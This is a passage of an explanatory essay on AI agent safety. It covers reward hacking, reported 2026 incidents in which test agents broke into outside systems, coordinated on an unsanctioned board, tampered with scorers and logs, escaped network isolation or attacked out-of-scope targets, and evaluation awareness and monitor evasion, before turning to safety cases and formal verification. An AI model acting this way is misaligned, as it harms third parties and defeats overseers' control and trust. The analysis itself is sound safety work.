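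An agent that has learned from human text doesn't start with random moves, so it finds these rewards far more often than the robot in the chain of junctions, but they are still rare on hard tasks. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the attempts that scored above the group's average. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 has a 98% chance of containing no success, which leaves training with nothing to strengthen.

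The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent passed. Suppose a genuine repair passes the tests 20% of the time, and quietly altering the tests works 90% of the time. Training will favour altering the tests, which is known as reward hacking. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the agent learns what an incorrect reward reinforces, rather than learning something else from a correct one.

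### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, whose platform hosts open-source models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says the hack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board.

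*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, describes an incident involving about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Within four hours, the agents had a general way of cheating on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A pass-or-fail score would reward this behaviour, although we can't tell from this incident alone how much of it came from training.

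The message board also affects how to interpret the test runs statistically. If 1,200 independent runs had all been clean, the zero-failure calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.25% with 95% confidence. But runs whose agents exchange messages aren't independent, even in separate sandboxes. One agent's discovery becomes available to all of them, so 1,200 runs may provide little more evidence than one.

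In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Despite the new precautions, a model in training got past the network isolation on September 20 and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

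OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cited Astra as a model held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

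During a routine cyber test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI reviewed 122 runs and found 19 out-of-scope actions across ten of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%).

Tests before release can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long tasks revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. These can catch the same failures if they recur, but a new kind of failure may still appear first in use.

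### Measured rates and what they leave open

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested in a simulation how often the model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people install, on targets outside the scope of its task. The model's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity, were switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

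AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed, local parts of the environment. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated the reply as approval. The theorems about mentors don't apply here, since they require a mentor who answers with a safe action.

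OpenAI's own test, modelled on the July incident, ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes a 0% rate for Astra in that test.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: the model goes beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: the model completes an out-of-scope attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

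A reader who saw only one row would misjudge the other. Developers may be good at removing failures they know about, which would explain a clean result on a test built from a known incident. Socket points out that the launch announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes them. OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That simulation is probably closer to everyday use than AISI's test, but it contains fewer situations likely to prompt an attack.

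None of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary use. To calculate one, a tester would need to know how often such situations arise. If one task in 10,000 resembled AISI's test, and Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of those tasks as it did there, it would complete an attack in about one task in 34,000 overall. If the classifiers stopped 99% of those attacks, the rate would fall to one in 3.4 million. AISI measured the 29.2%, but the other two inputs are assumptions, and the result depends on them just as much.

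The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. AISI calls simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated. This could distort the rate in either direction, since a model might attack because it believes nothing is at stake or behave well because it suspects that someone is watching. The incident with Mythos 5 shows that at least one model has taken such actions against real targets.

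If a model could always distinguish a test from real use, real situations would have had probability zero in testing. With this support shift, no number of simulated runs would give a bound for real ones. OpenAI's newer models seem to be moving in that direction. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the new model is also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. In a commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi predicts that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters, but grants that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch some attempts.

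### Safety cases in place of proof

OpenAI is working towards safety cases rather than offering a proof that its agents cause harm with less than some stated probability. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument therefore assumes that deployment stays within that context, and it may fail under distribution shift.

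The simplest safety case is that a system can't do serious harm because it lacks the ability. In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities. That argument no longer works for the strongest models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a simulated company's research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network was small, had no security staff, and ran with some protections turned off, so the result doesn't show that these models could defeat a well-defended company. Even so, the developer of such a capable model now has to show why it won't cause harm, or why it can't where it is deployed.

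In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the three technical parts of the guidelines. In alignment training, developers repair tasks that reward cheating, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and track whether the model recognises tests. For containment, they strengthen the sandboxes and let partly trained versions of the model try to break out. For monitoring, they use a live system that alerts a person and can pause a run before it leads to harm.

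The guidelines also cover who may approve a run. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to reply. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff don't respond to a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered vulnerability that might invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

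Much of this produces evidence that a developer can measure, but each part also needs an assumption about situations outside the measurements.

| Part of the safety case | What the developer can measure | What the developer has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | How often the model cheats or leaves its scope in tests | It behaves the same way in unfamiliar tasks and when it doesn't suspect a test |
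| Containment | Whether strong models escape when they try | The next model won't find a way out that the others missed |
| Monitoring | The share of known kinds of misbehaviour that raise an alert | New kinds resemble the known ones closely enough |
| Shutdown | The time from a stop order to the last output, which OpenAI puts at 35 seconds | Someone gives the order before the damage is irreversible |

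OpenAI relies on several layers so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail together. If each of three layers fails in 10% of dangerous cases and the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.1% of cases. If the same cause defeats all of them, they can all fail in up to 10% of cases. A common cause is plausible here, because a model that is good at recognising tests may also be good at hiding its plans from a monitor.

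A faster model can also get further before staff respond. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, an alert should follow within 30 minutes of a concern, and staff then have up to 30 more minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to pause the activity. In AISI's test on the company network, the median successful run took 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an hour is about 2% of the first run and 6% of the second. The harm may come well before the end of a run.

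The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model inside or outside the company. In its November post, OpenAI extends safety reviews to those stages. It also says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it trains its frontier models without live internet access. Neither published account of the guidelines mentions an upper limit on the probability of harm, so a reviewer with a veto has to decide how much risk is acceptable. These reviewers work for the company that wants the model, although the guidelines give auditors access to check the case.

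By December, OpenAI's leaders wanted a similar rule for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. The proposal doesn't specify how the rule would be enforced. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but outsiders can't verify the values OpenAI has published for its models.

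### Proving safety against a world model

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that tests and arguments of this kind are not enough for highly capable systems. They propose a family of methods with three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
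- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A shield, which has a safety model, a rule and a calculation of permitted actions, is a small example of an approach that Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend to much more general systems. Rare rewards wouldn't weaken the proof, because it doesn't depend on how the agent learned.

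The words "relative to the world model" matter a great deal. Suppose an episode has at most T steps, and the model's transition probabilities differ from the real ones by a total variation of at most ε at each step. Then

P(harm in the world) ≤ P(harm in the model) + T × ε

As in worst-case training, small errors at each step add up. If the verifier proves a limit of 0.01% for 100 steps and ε is 0.001, the limit for the real world is about 10%. To bring it down to 0.1%, ε would have to be at most 0.000009.

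The approach looks best where a pessimistic world model is acceptable. If the model includes every harmful outcome that can happen, along with many that can't, the error term disappears. Engineers similarly design a bridge for a heavier load than it will ever carry. A proof can also be far easier to check than to find, so people might safely use a proof written by an AI system they don't trust.

This approach suits software particularly well because programs, unlike physical environments, have exact descriptions. In 2009, researchers proved that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, matches its specification, assuming that the hardware works correctly. A proof about a sandbox could in principle cover anything the agent inside might do, including behaviour that no test has produced.

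In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs concern symbols, which only approximate the physical world. He argues that the most serious threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complicated to model in the necessary detail, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. He also doubts that AI will improve such models soon enough to help.

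Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee relative to a model that people can inspect and criticise, not certainty about the world. A pessimistic model also doesn't need every detail of the physics. To prove that a robot won't hit anyone, a designer can use an upper limit on how fast people move, without predicting where they will go. This works for narrow tasks with a few relevant quantities. It is much less convincing for an agent that can write to strangers or order materials, because nobody knows what to put in the model, and if the model allowed for every possible reaction, almost no action could be proved safe.

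Dickson's gap between description and reality also exists inside computers. AISI built its simulated company with a specialist security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Even so, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The model that escaped isolation at OpenAI in September also exploited a configuration error. A proof based on the intended design would not have revealed either error, though one based on the actual configuration might have if it had covered the faulty part.

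### Correcting the world model during use

Delgrange proposes that agents learn a world model, check it and correct it while they work. The paper is a research agenda with no experiments. Its running example is an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots.

The agenda starts with the designer writing a rule such as "eventually deliver while always avoiding collisions", which software translates into a reward function. Learning from rules in ordinary temporal logic is intractable in general, so Delgrange favours logics that discount the future, some of which allow PAC guarantees. Like SOOPER's budget, a discounted rule can give too little weight to accidents late in a long task.

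A verifier also runs alongside the agent as it learns. It could be based on safe policy improvement, which keeps all the world models that are consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is better under every one of them. This resembles planning against an uncertainty set, except that the set comes from data. Existing methods of this kind need a lot of data and don't scale to general environments.

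The system also estimates how reliable its model is in each place. Suppose the agent trained mostly in the main corridor and now finds a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its training data doesn't include the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracks coverage would mark the route as uncertified. This works for places the agent has rarely visited, but not for a familiar place that has changed, such as a floor where cardboard now covers a hole.

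For changes the agent does notice, Delgrange suggests using a language model:

1. The language model proposes a specification for the new situation, or splits the task into parts.
2. It writes a small program that describes how the new surroundings seem to work.
3. A verifier checks the program against the specification and returns any counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program, and the agent uses it to plan.
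5. The agent acts, collects new observations and repeats the process.

For instance, if a corridor is blocked, the language model would revise the specification and the program, and the agent would plan another route. Delgrange acknowledges that the programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow for repeated revisions, and that errors can grow as the specification drifts.

The paper also suggests training the language model on another pass-or-fail reward, the verifier's verdict. A program that leaves out the forklifts is easier to prove safe than one that includes them, so training could favour incomplete world models. The designer would also have to reward accurate predictions, but that wouldn't penalise a model for leaving out a forklift that nobody has seen.

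### A world model inside the agent

A capable agent may already contain the world model needed for a safety proof. *General Agents Contain World Models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices reveal the transition probabilities of its environment.

The proof works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose a tester wants to know how often a robot skids when it drives forward. The tester gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: by skidding at most k times in n attempts, or by skidding more than k times. The robot's first move commits it to one of them. A competent robot picks the likelier option, so the value of k at which its choice changes reveals roughly how many skids it expects. The error in the recovered probability is at most

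√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

- P is the true probability.
- n is the number of successive subgoals in the longest goals the agent can handle.
- δ is how far the agent may fall short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate.

With n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, the tester can recover a 10% chance of skidding to within 1.4 percentage points. For a fall with a probability of 0.1%, the error can be 0.15 points, which is more than the probability itself, so the tester can't distinguish a rare hazard from an impossible one. Recovering that probability to within 0.01 points would require an agent that can handle goals with about 220,000 subgoals.

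This would supply the world model for a proof of safety, but neither the specification nor the verifier. One advantage is that the recovered model could include hazards that the agent has learned about but its designers never listed. However, the theorem requires the agent to be competent at all the goals in question, in the environment where it will work. If the agent has never met cardboard over a pit, the model recovered from its choices may wrongly show the floor as solid.

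The theorem also assumes a finite, unchanging environment that the agent fully observes, in which every state can be reached from every other. A pit with no way out violates the last condition, so the theorem doesn't cover the irreversible errors that matter most. Full observation fails too, because a language-model agent doesn't see the complete state of the computers it works on. If the agent recognises the tester's questions as a test, it may also choose differently than it would in use. It would then fail the theorem's requirement of competence on the goals in those questions, yet the tester might see only a plausible but incorrect world model.
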